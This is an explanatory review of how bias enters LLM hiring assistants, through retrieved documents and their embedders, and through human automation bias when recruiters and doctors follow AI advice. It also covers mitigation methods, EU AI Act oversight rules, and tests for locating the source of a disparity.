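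Stereotypes about one kind of group can also affect answers about another. The collection had no section on nationality, so about two-thirds of the documents retrieved for nationality questions were about race. GPT-3.5's score on those questions still rose from 17.75 to 24.09.

### When the context settles the answer

The documents had much less effect when the question included enough evidence to answer it. With stereotyped documents, o4-mini still answered about 96% of these gender questions correctly, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's bias score moved only from 1.19 to −0.50.

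Strong evidence can limit how much retrieved documents change an answer. Suppose the documents triple the odds that a model gives the stereotyped answer. If the odds were even, the probability of that answer rises from 50% to 75%. If the evidence had already reduced the odds to 1 to 99, they become 3 to 99, and the probability rises only from 1% to about 3%.

On the same questions, the scores of some other models shifted more. GPT-3.5's went from −9.33 to 7.14 and Mistral-7B-Instruct's from 0.50 to 14.09, so clear evidence does not prevent such shifts in every generator.

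An application usually shows whether someone has a bookkeeping certificate but rarely shows whether they have "leadership potential", so retrieved text can influence the assistant's answer about leadership more. The recruiter can reduce this risk by asking the assistant questions it can answer from the applications.

### Mixed, cleaned and ordinary collections

A collection made up entirely of stereotypes is a stress test. Few firms have such a collection, and searching a typical firm's documents for bookkeepers would mostly return text about bookkeeping. Zhang and colleagues came somewhat closer to real use by varying the share of stereotyped documents.

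| Stereotyped share of the collection | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 10.02 | −2.38 |
| 100% | 24.01 | 4.61 |
| 75% | 20.73 | 2.63 |
| 50% | 15.43 | −3.08 |
| 25% | 11.50 | −5.26 |
| 0% | 10.17 | −8.43 |

The score fell steadily in both models as the share fell. But an even mixture left the smaller model more biased than it was without documents, and the larger one about the same. These mixtures contain only sentences about social groups, so they probably overstate the effect of an ordinary archive.

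*No Free Lunch* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), first released in 2024, tested models such as Llama 2 and GPT-4o and found that removing unfair documents was not enough to stop retrieval from making answers less fair. Unfair documents skewed the answers even when they made up only 20% of the collection. With no unfair documents, fairness was still worse than without retrieval in most categories tested, and consistently so for age, gender and socioeconomic status. Hu, Wu and colleagues suggest that the documents made the models more confident, so they answered "I do not know" less often. Qwen's results with reversed documents fit this explanation.

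Their cleaned collection was unusual, however, because every document gave a definite answer to a question much like those in the test. For the BBQ test, they made the fair documents from questions with clear evidence, each paired with its correct answer. Retrieving several such examples may well lead a model to give a definite answer too. The result is a good reason to measure how often a model answers "unknown" after cleaning a collection, but it is weaker evidence that harmless text in general makes models less fair.

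Later work with ordinary text found the opposite. In *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, Parihar and Cheng (2026) gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct five 250-word passages from either Wikipedia or a large web crawl. Their main bias score, where lower means less biased, fell from 2.72 without documents to 2.33 with Wikipedia and 2.31 with the web text. It fell in nine of ten categories and rose for socioeconomic status. They think varied text disrupts the model's usual associations.

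The benefit disappeared when Parihar and Cheng asked the model to reason step by step. The score was then 2.77 without documents and 3.41 or 3.53 with them. They maintain that retrieval still helps here, because some correlations between bias and negative language became weaker, but their overall scores were worse with retrieval. They ran each test once and their main results have no margins of error, so the size of these differences is uncertain. Still, a firm whose assistant reasons before answering should test it in that mode.

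### A linear equation for the whole system

In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) examined how the biases of a RAG system's parts combine. They asked questions with many correct answers, such as who is a famous athlete, and measured bias as the share of answers that were women minus the share that were men, which ranges from −1 (all men) to 1 (all women). A second set of questions offered a liberal and a conservative answer, scored from −1 (all liberal) to 1 (all conservative).

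They fine-tuned 120 versions of a small embedder to favour documents about women or documents with conservative views, to varying degrees. They then connected 40 of them, 20 for each topic, to six generators, which made 240 systems. For each generator and topic, the results lay close to a straight line:

system bias = sensitivity × embedder bias + generator bias + noise

The embedder bias is the average skew of the top document the search returns, so it includes any skew in the collection. The generator bias is the skew of the model's answers when it receives no document. Sensitivity is the share of a change in embedder bias that reaches the answer. At 1 the whole change reaches it, and at 0 none does. The noise term covers other effects of adding a document, such as those due to its quality or relevance.

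On the gender questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a generator bias of −0.52. Assume a sensitivity of 0.8 and no noise. For a system bias of zero, the embedder bias E must satisfy:

0.8 × E − 0.52 = 0, so E = 0.52/0.8 = 0.65

If every document is about one man or one woman, the search would have to return a document about a woman for 82.5% of the questions to make the system neutral. A neutral embedder would leave the system with a bias of −0.52, so making each part fairer on its own may not be the best way to make the whole system fair.

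Llama 3.1 8B's system actually reached zero bias at a lower embedder bias, 0.38. With the original embedder, whose bias was −0.25, the system bias was −0.62. A line through these two points has a slope of about 0.98 (0.62/0.63) and gives a system bias of about −0.37 for a neutral embedder. By this rough estimate, sensitivity is close to 1 and the noise term is about +0.15.

This noise is a consistent shift rather than random scatter. A likely reason is that the equation adds the generator's own preference in full, even though that preference has less effect when the generator takes its answer from the document. The equation can also give impossible values at the extremes. In the example with a sensitivity of 0.8, an embedder bias of −1 gives a system bias of −1.32, which is below the minimum.

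### When the parts pull in different directions

Kim and colleagues call the interaction between the biases of the model, the embedder and the collection "bias conflict". These biases may reinforce or oppose one another. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with Llama 3.1 8B. Without documents, the model chose liberal answers far more often than conservative ones, for a bias of −0.72. A single document from a balanced political collection reduced this to −0.30. On gender, the same model started almost neutral, at −0.073, but its retriever mostly returned biographies of men and had a bias of −0.80. With one retrieved biography, the system's bias was also −0.80.

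The same model had a gender bias of −0.52 in one study and −0.073 in the other. Kim and colleagues asked for any name, while Zhao and colleagues offered a choice between a particular man and a particular woman. Generator bias can vary with the question, so a firm cannot measure it once and use that value in every equation.

Refusals also complicate the measurement, because they count as zero. Mistral 7B had a gender bias of exactly 0 without documents because it refused every question. With one document, it refused 0.9% of them and its bias was −0.782. Gemma 2 9B had a mild political bias of −0.10 without documents, but it refused 89% of the 200 questions, and its 22 answers must have been 21 liberal and one conservative. With one document, it answered 169 questions and its overall bias was slightly worse, at −0.165, even though the answers it gave were far more balanced.

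### Offsetting one bias with another

Kim and colleagues conclude that developers can correct a whole system's bias by deliberately biasing the embedder in the opposite direction. An embedder with 109 million weights offset the gender bias of a generator with 405 billion. The embedders that balanced the gender answers also remained useful for ordinary searches, scoring between 0.519 and 0.528 on a standard test of whether the top result is relevant, compared with 0.526 for the original. Some of those that balanced the political answers lost more, with the lowest scoring 0.481.

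But such a balance is fragile because it depends on two errors cancelling out, and either may change when the firm replaces its model, adds documents or asks about something else.

Kim and colleagues moved the same embedders to different collections and found similar straight lines, although the political embedders covered a narrower range of bias there. They also built small collections with equal numbers of documents on each side, then varied the proportions. The embedder that balanced the answers at the start still did so after small changes, but with larger changes the system's bias changed along with the collection's. Heavily fine-tuned embedders no longer followed a straight line.

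This answers the objection for a collection that changes slowly, but replacing the generator is a bigger problem. Balancing the political answers required an embedder bias of 0.04 for Llama 3.1 405B and 0.53 for Mistral 7B. An embedder adjusted for Mistral would push Llama's answers well towards the conservative side. No embedder could balance Qwen 2 7B's political answers, because its bias was strong and its sensitivity low. For example, a generator with a bias of −0.8 and a sensitivity of 0.3 would need an embedder bias of 2.67, but the maximum is 1.

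Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot choose the right embedder without building a validation test for the particular system. They also note that they corrected gender and political bias separately, and that sensitivity may change with the task or prompt. An engineer would therefore have to repeat the measurement after every change of model or prompt.

Skewing the search to offset the generator's preference creates a more basic problem in hiring. When someone asks for a famous athlete, a search that favours women still leads to a correct answer. But the hiring assistant searches job applications, so a skewed search would exclude qualified people because of their group, which could itself amount to disparate treatment under US law.

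### Making the generator less responsive

A firm could instead try to protect the generator from biased text. Zhang and colleagues tested several ways to do this with the stereotyped collection. The most consistent was to have GPT-3.5 first write a neutral summary of the documents, which lowered GPT-3.5's own score from 14.53 to 6.38 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 24.01 to 18.30.

Prompting was less reliable. In one method, the model first answers with the social groups hidden, then answers again with an instruction to ignore stereotypes. Without retrieval, this cut Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 10.02 to 0.69. With stereotyped documents, the score was 23.0, almost as high as without the method. The method worked very well for GPT-3.5 but raised Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's score from 4.61 to 16.76.

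Zhang and colleagues favour further preference training, which lowered the scores of all three models they tried it on. But it did not always make a model less responsive to documents. Stereotyped documents added 14.0 points to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score before this training and 15.4 afterwards. Its final score fell only because its score without those documents was lower than before. In the other two models, the documents added about two points less after the training.

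Hu and colleagues found that filters for toxic text and cautionary prompts also helped, but the filtered systems remained less fair than the same models without retrieval.

### Choosing documents with the answer in mind

Most assistants pass several documents to the generator, whereas Kim and colleagues used one. Zhao and colleagues extended the equation by giving each place in the list its own sensitivity. Suppose the sensitivity is 0.5 for the first document and 0.3 for the second, and the generator has a bias of −0.2. If the first document is a biography of a woman and the second is a biography of a man, the system's bias is 0.5 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 0. Reversing the order of the same two documents changes it to −0.5 + 0.3 − 0.2 = −0.4.

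They estimated the weights by varying the group at each position and recording the answers. Llama generally gave more weight to early documents, while Qwen weighted them more evenly on politics and favoured later ones on gender. The equation predicted new combinations well in most cases. It did worst for Gemma with five documents on gender, explaining only about 40% of the variation, perhaps because Gemma refused so many questions.

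The selection method, FARO, starts with the 20 most relevant documents for each question. It looks for the most relevant lists that keep the predicted bias, averaged over all questions, within 0.1 of zero, by raising or lowering each document's relevance score according to the document's group and the weight of the place it would occupy in the list. The table gives some of the results. A relevance of 1 means the method kept the most relevant documents, and 0 means it chose the least relevant of the 20.

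| Model and topic | Documents | Bias before | Bias after | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, politics | 2 | −0.26 | −0.04 | 0.98 |
| Llama, gender | 2 | −0.80 | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Qwen, politics | 2 | −0.38 | 0.14 | 0.82 |
| Gemma, gender | 5 | −0.42 | −0.25 | 0.97 |

The measured bias was within the limit in 17 of the 24 combinations of model, topic and number of documents. Qwen's political answers overshot and became conservative on average. On gender, three of the four models exceeded the limit with five documents. Relevance fell more on gender than on politics because the collection had fewer biographies of women to choose from.

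These results also bear on the objection about fragility. Zhao and colleagues applied the weights from one set of political questions to another set on different topics, and the systems remained less biased than with ordinary retrieval. But the weights changed somewhat, and both sets used the same format, so this is limited evidence about what would happen on a different task. The limit also applies to an average, so an assistant could meet it by favouring men for every engineering question and women for every nursing question.

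Other methods from 2026 work on the generator as well as the documents. *Fair RAG* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reorders the documents towards a target mix of groups, estimates the remaining skew, and makes small corrections to the generator's probabilities, mainly in close decisions. In a test on classifying people's occupations, it produced the smallest disparity of the methods compared, with little loss of accuracy. *DebiasRAG* (2026) instead retrieves extra text chosen to counter the bias a particular question is likely to trigger. Neither method requires retraining the generator.

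All these methods evaluate the selection of documents by its effect on the answer. Kim and Diaz (2024), in *Towards Fair RAG*, instead evaluate it by whether the documents themselves get a fair share of exposure and citations. A firm may care only about the answer when the documents are background material such as salary guides, but when they are job applications, exposure matters in itself.

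## Automation bias: how people take up a model's output

After the assistant ranks the applicants, a recruiter decides whom to interview. The head of recruitment suspects that recruiters often just approve the names at the top. If so, the firm's decisions will repeat any skew in the list, whether it comes from the training text, the way the model learns or the search.

Automation bias, or over-reliance on automated output, causes two kinds of error, which *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) calls commission errors and omission errors. People make a commission error when they act on wrong advice without checking it properly, for example by rejecting a good bookkeeper because the assistant gave her a low score. They make an omission error when they miss something because the system did not flag it, for example when they fail to notice that the search skipped every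 scanned application. Commission errors are easier to study because researchers can plant wrong advice and count how many people accept it.

### Over-reliance, trust and anchoring

Following a system's advice is often sensible. Suppose an AI assistant judges 95% of job applicants correctly, a recruiter judges 80% correctly, and the recruiter cannot tell which of the assistant's judgements are wrong. The recruiter's best policy is then to accept them all, including the wrong 5%. Accepting a mistake is therefore not enough to show automation bias; the recruiter must also have relied on the assistant more than its record and the available evidence justified.

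*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) also separates reliance, a behavior, from trust, an attitude. A recruiter may distrust a model's ranking of applicants and still approve it because they don't have time to read 50 applications.

People adjust their reliance to a system's record, though perhaps not enough. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), 577 people watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on another diagram, with a reward of 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents respectively. At the success rates they had seen, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents, so bids fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. People who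 had seen only one failure seem to have relied on the tool too little, although success also depended on their own instructions to it, and they may have allowed for that.

Anchoring is the pull of a number or opinion that a person meets early on, whether it comes from a machine, a colleague or chance. Researchers often measure it by the weight a person gives to advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

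If a recruiter scores an applicant at 40, sees the assistant's score of 60 and settles on 50, the recruiter has given the assistant's score a weight of 0.5. That is reasonable if the assistant's score is independent of the recruiter's and about as accurate. Rosbach and colleagues treat anchoring on a machine's advice as one form of automation bias, but anchoring only does harm when people give the advice too much weight.

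Confirmation bias means favouring evidence for what one already believes. A recruiter who already doubts an applicant and welcomes a model's low score shows confirmation bias, while one who liked the applicant and changes her mind because of the score, with nothing in the application to support it, shows automation bias. Both reject the applicant, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by finding out what they thought before they saw the score.

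### How reliance becomes a disparity

Automation bias is a tendency in people, and it doesn't change the model's output. It still counts as a source of bias in language-model systems because the decision affects applicants, and because the system's designers influence how much people rely on the output. They do this through what the screen shows, in what order, and how much work it takes to disagree.

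When reviewers rely on a model's skewed advice, their own decisions can favor one group over another. Suppose the model recommends 60% of applicants from group A and 40% of equally qualified applicants from group B, a gap of 20 percentage points. Reviewers follow the recommendation 90% of the time. In the remaining cases, they ignore it and accept half of each group. They therefore accept 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 50% = 59% of group A and 0.9 × 40% + 0.1 × 50% = 41% of group B, a gap of 18 percentage points.

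A disparity can also arise when the advice is even-handed but people check it unevenly. Suppose the assistant rejects half of each group, and reviewers overturn 20% of the rejections in group A but only 5% in group B. The reviewers then reverse the outcome for 10% of all applicants in group A and 2.5% in group B, a gap of 7.5 percentage points.

| | Group A | Group B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
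| Skewed advice | 60% | 40% | 20 |
| Decisions after review | 59% | 41% | 18 |
| Even-handed advice | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Decisions after uneven review | 60% | 52.5% | 7.5 |

A test of the language model alone would miss the gap in the last row. The uneven review might be justified if the assistant had wrongly rejected more people from group A. If its mistakes were spread evenly, the reviewers relied on it too much for group B, perhaps because they expected people in that group to be rejected. If so, automation bias and ordinary prejudice both contributed to the gap, and the figures don't show how much each contributed.

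### Biased recommendations about job applicants

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested how much bias in a model's advice carries over into people's hiring decisions. The 90% figure comes from this résumé-screening experiment. They recruited 528 participants online in the United States and analyzed 1,526 hiring tasks.

In each task, a participant read a job description and five CVs and had four minutes to choose three people to interview. Two candidates were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, and other people had rated the work histories of all four as similar in quality. The fifth candidate was unqualified, which helped to disguise the purpose of the study and showed which participants were paying attention. Names and memberships of student or ethnic associations signalled race. Eight of the 16 jobs were high-status, such as nurse practitioner,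 and eight were low-status, such as housekeeper.

The researchers simulated the recommendations so that they could control the bias. Neutral advice recommended one White and one non-White candidate. Moderately biased advice favoured White candidates about as often as three real embedding models had in a simulated search, or favoured non-White candidates at those rates instead. Severely biased advice recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other.

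Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people of one race and one of the other. Wilson and colleagues therefore estimated how often White candidates would be the majority of those chosen. The table compares this estimate with how often the advice favoured White candidates, averaged over the three racial comparisons.

| Advice | High-status jobs: advice | High-status jobs: people | Low-status jobs: advice | Low-status jobs: people |
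|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% | – | 41% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% | 50% | 54% |
| Moderate, for White candidates | 74% | 75% | 77% | 70% |
| Moderate, against them | 26% | 25% | 24% | 23% |
| Severe, for White candidates | 100% | 90% | 100% | 85% |
| Severe, against them | 0% | 9% | 0% | 14% |

People's hiring choices did not differ significantly from the AI's advice when its bias was moderate. When the bias was severe, they followed the advice slightly less closely but still went along with it in 85% to 91% of tasks. In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), Kyra Wilson describes participants as willing to accept the bias unless it was obvious, but the results for severe bias suggest that most accepted it even then.

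The percentages in the table are larger than the gaps in selection rates because everyone had to choose three candidates. If White candidates are the majority of those chosen in 90% of tasks, 95% of them and 55% of the equally qualified others get an interview, a gap of 40 points. If they are the majority in 75% of tasks, the gap is 25 points.

The experiment clearly shows that people can pass on a machine's bias. It is a weaker test of whether they ignore evidence against the advice, because the four main candidates were equally good. Participants could use the recommendation to break a tie without choosing a worse candidate, and the only sign of a problem was the racial pattern in the recommendations. Each participant saw only three sets of recommendations, with different biases, so they had little chance to notice a pattern over time. Real recruiters also have more at stake. Participants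 chose the unqualified candidate in 345 of the original 2,300 tasks (15%). Wilson and colleagues excluded those tasks, but these choices suggest that some participants were not reading closely.

Even participants who called the recommendations poor became much less likely to prefer White candidates for high-status jobs when the advice was severely biased against those candidates. Hiring experience and knowledge of AI made no clear difference to how much the advice influenced participants. These analyses were exploratory, but their results fit Ibrahim and colleagues' distinction between trust and reliance.

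### Doctors given wrong advice

Medical cases usually have a right answer, so experiments with doctors can show whether people accept wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. All had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a model's output critically.

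In a randomized trial, doctors received ChatGPT's recommendations on six cases. For half of the doctors, three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the others 84.9%, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases where both received correct advice, the difference on the other three averages about 28 points. The trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may come from the benefit of correct advice to the comparison group rather than harm from the wrong advice.

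An experiment can measure both the errors a model's advice corrects and the errors it causes if doctors answer before they see the advice. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 doctors 16 dermatology questions each. After answering, the doctors saw an answer from a retrieval-augmented model called CORA, along with its sources, and could change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

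Chanda and colleagues then looked only at cases in which relying on CORA could make a difference. Doctors switched to the right answer 64.3% of the time when they were wrong and CORA was right, and kept the right answer 64.6% of the time when CORA was wrong. Perfect judgement would give 100% on both measures, while blind acceptance would give 100% on the first and 0% on the second. These doctors were fairly selective, but they still abandoned a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases in which CORA contradicted it.

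Rosbach and colleagues report an automation bias rate of only 7% in pathology. They had 28 experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with predictions from an image-recognition model. An estimate counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, the minimum for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgements, an expert who had been right alone followed a wrong prediction to the wrong side of 25%.

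The 7% and the 35% are not comparable. The 7% is a share of all 560 judgements, including those in which bad advice could not have overturned a correct answer because the prediction was right or the expert had already been wrong. The rate would be higher if it covered only the cases in which this error was possible. However, some experts might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without advice, and no group repeated the task unaided to measure how many would.

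In the pathology study, the model's advice brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, but it moved 38 judgements from the right side of the threshold to the wrong one and only 29 the other way. A hospital that used the estimates to decide who gets the DNA test might have been better off without the model.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a mammography study by Dratsch and colleagues in which wrong advice had a much larger effect. The 27 radiologists first received ten correct suggestions, to establish the system's credibility, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Experience reduced the effect but did not remove it. The suggestions only purported to come from an AI product,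 and users might soon lose confidence in a real one that was wrong 30% of the time.

### What the interface contributes

The recruiter's assistant shows its ranking before the recruiter has read any applications. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) conclude from earlier studies that people rely on AI more when they see its recommendation before forming their own view. A recruiter who already knows that an applicant ranked 41st may read the application looking for the reason for that rank.

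How much effort it takes to disagree also matters. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Each person saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure. Half of the participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while the other half also had to enter the correct one.

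People who had to enter the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, but this difference disappeared in an analysis that accounted for other factors. The extra work therefore led people to accept more suggestions without making them less accurate overall. This could still matter in hiring. If recruiters have to explain in writing why they want to interview someone the assistant rejected, but don't have to explain agreeing with it, wrongly rejected applicants may be less likely to get an interview.

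Participants in the experiment missed some errors for reasons other than over-reliance. They caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the accounting rules. No group worked without suggestions, so the experiment did not measure how many of these errors people would have made alone. A wrong judgement about an applicant's potential is probably more like the accounting errors than the mixed-up digits. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify.

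Unlike older decision software, language models can fluently explain any recommendation, including a wrong one. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that a confident tone, a tidy structure and citations lead people to mistake a polished answer for a reliable one. That is plausible, but *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the medical studies it reviewed had not directly tested whether fluent language increases automation bias.

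Chanda and colleagues' results on citations come closest. After seeing CORA's answer, the doctors judged whether the cited sources supported it. The table shows what they did next in the cases that mattered.

| Situation | At least one source seemed to support CORA | No source seemed to |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: switched to the right answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
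| Doctor right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Doctors were more likely to accept CORA's answer when its sources seemed to support it, whether the answer was right or wrong. This helped them overall, because CORA was right more often in those cases. But the numbers in the bottom row are small, and the researchers did not vary the citations at random. Doctors who were unsure of their answers may have been more likely to see support in the sources and more likely to switch.

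Other kinds of explanation do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, which *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises, systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. A note explaining why an applicant ranked 41st could likewise make a poor reason sound well thought out.

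Firms partly control time pressure, since they decide how many applications a recruiter must clear in an hour. In half of the pathology tasks, the experts had ten seconds per image. They crossed the threshold on wrong advice 19 times out of 280, as often as without the limit. But in those cases their estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 without the limit. The weight they gave to the model's prediction rose from 0.41 to 0.48 under the time limit.

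### Tests of remedies

Ziadeh and Knoche report that asking people to decide before they see the advice can lead to more appropriate reliance and more accurate decisions. But it does not remove the bias. Doctors in the CORA study committed to an answer first, yet when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong answer, they still gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases.

Seeing the AI's advice first is not always harmful. *AI Consilium* describes a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors used AI for either a first or a second opinion. Both arrangements improved their diagnoses compared with conventional resources.

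In hiring, recruiters who decide before seeing the assistant's output have to read the applications it was supposed to read for them. A firm could limit this to a random sample, or to applicants near the cut-off, where a mistake is most likely to change the result. Deciding first would also bring back more of the recruiter's own judgement, including any bias in it.

Some experimental evidence supports showing users how reliable a recommendation is. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), who also ran the trial in Pakistan, tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. They gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light based on assessments by three other language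 models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial tested the two signals together, so it cannot show which one helped. The traffic light also depends on the other models detecting the error. They may well detect a wrong diagnosis that researchers have inserted but miss a prejudice that many models share. All 19 models in Törnberg's study rated writers of African American English as less hireable, so three of them checking a fourth would probably have given the biased rating a green light.

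Beck and colleagues also tried to reduce automation bias by offering half of their participants a chance of a bonus for accuracy. This had no clear effect, though the bonus was only £0.75 and went to the most accurate 10%. They also made the first three suggestions either all right or all wrong, which did not change how people treated the later ones. This result contrasts with the reasoning behind the mammography study, which opened with ten correct suggestions to build confidence.

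Participants' attitudes to AI mattered more. Some of Beck and colleagues' participants had answered survey questions about AI and automation a week before the task, and those with a less favourable view caught more errors and were more accurate. A firm might therefore want a few sceptics among its reviewers, but the finding is a correlation, and telling people to be sceptical may not have the same effect.

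Wilson and colleagues tested an intervention similar to workplace training on unconscious bias. Some participants took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link racial groups with high or low status, before they chose candidates. These participants chose people who did not fit the stereotype for the job about 13% more often. However, none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant, and for Asian candidates the change was that participants chose them less often for low-status jobs. The test seems to have affected participants' own stereotypes more than their reliance on the advice.

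### Experts doing their own work

The case against a large, general automation bias rests on who takes part in the experiments. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies of AI that explains its recommendations and found nine with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of those with evidence used crowd workers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether an offender would commit another crime. Two had participants with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their own work. Three had experts doing realistic tasks, and these found much weaker evidence. All four studies that found no automation bias also used experts on realistic tasks. (The breakdown adds up to ten studies with evidence instead of nine, so the counts are approximate.)

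Crowd workers earn more by finishing quickly, so they may accept the machine's answer to save effort when they would not risk doing so in their own jobs. This objection applies directly to the hiring experiment by Wilson and colleagues and the annotation experiment by Beck and colleagues. It applies less to the studies of doctors and pathologists, who were doing something close to their normal work. But even they were judging test cases with no patient waiting, and in the trials where researchers planted the errors, half of the recommendations were wrong.

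Evidence from real consultations is scarcer. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the help of a chatbot. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two kinds of note, and diagnosis, tests ordered and treatment did not differ significantly. The doctors do not seem to have copied the chatbot's assessments wholesale. However, notes can also look alike when the chatbot and the doctor agree, so the comparison does not show what the doctors would have done with a wrong assessment.

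Recruiters are experts with a stake in the outcome, which should make them more careful than crowd workers. But Ziadeh and Knoche also found that most of the studies with evidence of automation bias involved predicting the future from incomplete information, as shortlisting does. Recruiters also rarely learn how a rejected applicant would have done the job, so they have little chance to discover the assistant's mistakes. Neither the 90% from the online experiment nor the results from doctors therefore give a good estimate for professional recruiters, and a firm would have to measure how much its own recruiters rely on the assistant.

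### Human oversight in EU law

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act mentions automation bias by name. It requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, the people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output and stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. As Gao and colleagues note, the Act classes recruitment systems as high-risk, so the duty would cover a shortlisting assistant.

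Requiring awareness may not be enough to prevent automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of training on the strengths and weaknesses of language models, but wrong recommendations still lowered their scores. The training may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings article by the researchers who ran the résumé experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people cannot adequately identify and correct the bias that reaches them. A recruiter who doesn't notice the bias may see no reason to override a recommendation, even with the power to do so.

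Under the Act as passed in 2024, Article 14 was to apply to recruitment systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to December 2027 at the latest, so a firm should check the date in the current text of the Act.

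## Finding which source produced a disparity

The recruiter's firm can find out whether a source contributes to its shortlisting gap by changing that source, keeping everything else the same and measuring the gap again. If the firm replaced the search index and the language model in the same week and the gap fell from nine percentage points to four, nobody could tell which replacement had helped.

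| Source | What to change | What to hold fixed | What counts as evidence | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-data inheritance | The suspect pattern in the training text, followed by retraining | Model design, amount of text, training procedure | The disparity moves with the pattern, across several seeds | Chance differences between runs; edits that also change topic or style |
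| Inductive bias | The order of the applicants, or the model's design | The applicants and request, or the training text | The disparity changes although the content is the same | Labels that move with position; order preferences learned from text |
| Retrieval bias | Answer without retrieval, or swap the index or the embedder | Generator, prompt and request | The disparity changes with the documents found | Refusals that count as zero bias; a new embedder that is simply worse at finding good matches |
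| Automation bias | Whether and when people see the advice: compare people alone, model alone and both together | Applicants, advice and type of reviewer | Decisions move towards the advice even where it is wrong | Reviewers who choose when to use the advice |

Most of these tests show where a disparity enters the system. Learning why a model has it usually requires retraining the model.

### Running the tests

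Testing a model without retrieval works for questions it can answer from memory, such as naming a famous athlete. A hiring assistant cannot rank applicants it has never seen, so a firm testing one would have to bypass the search and give the model a fixed set of applications from equally qualified people in each group. Any gap between the groups in the results would then come from the model or the prompt.

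If the gap grows when the firm switches the search back on, the firm still has to separate the effect of the index from that of the embedder. Kim and colleagues call the two biases inseparable, because the skew of the top document depends on both. Their original embedder had a gender bias of −0.25 on one collection and −0.52 on another, although the questions may have differed too. A single measurement cannot separate the two effects, but the firm can test several embedders on one index and then several indexes with one embedder. An application missing from the index stays missing whichever embedder the firm uses, so a gap that persists with every embedder suggests a fault in the index. The exception is when all the embedders share a bias, such as one toward short documents.

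The firm can also set the mix of documents directly. Zhao and colleagues divide a collection by group, search each part separately and fill each place in the list from one group or the other, choosing the probability of each. They keep the retriever and generator the same. This measures how the generator responds to a skewed list, but not how skewed the firm's own search is. Refusals count as zero bias, so Zhao and colleagues advise reading the bias score alongside the share of questions a model answers and the balance among those answers.

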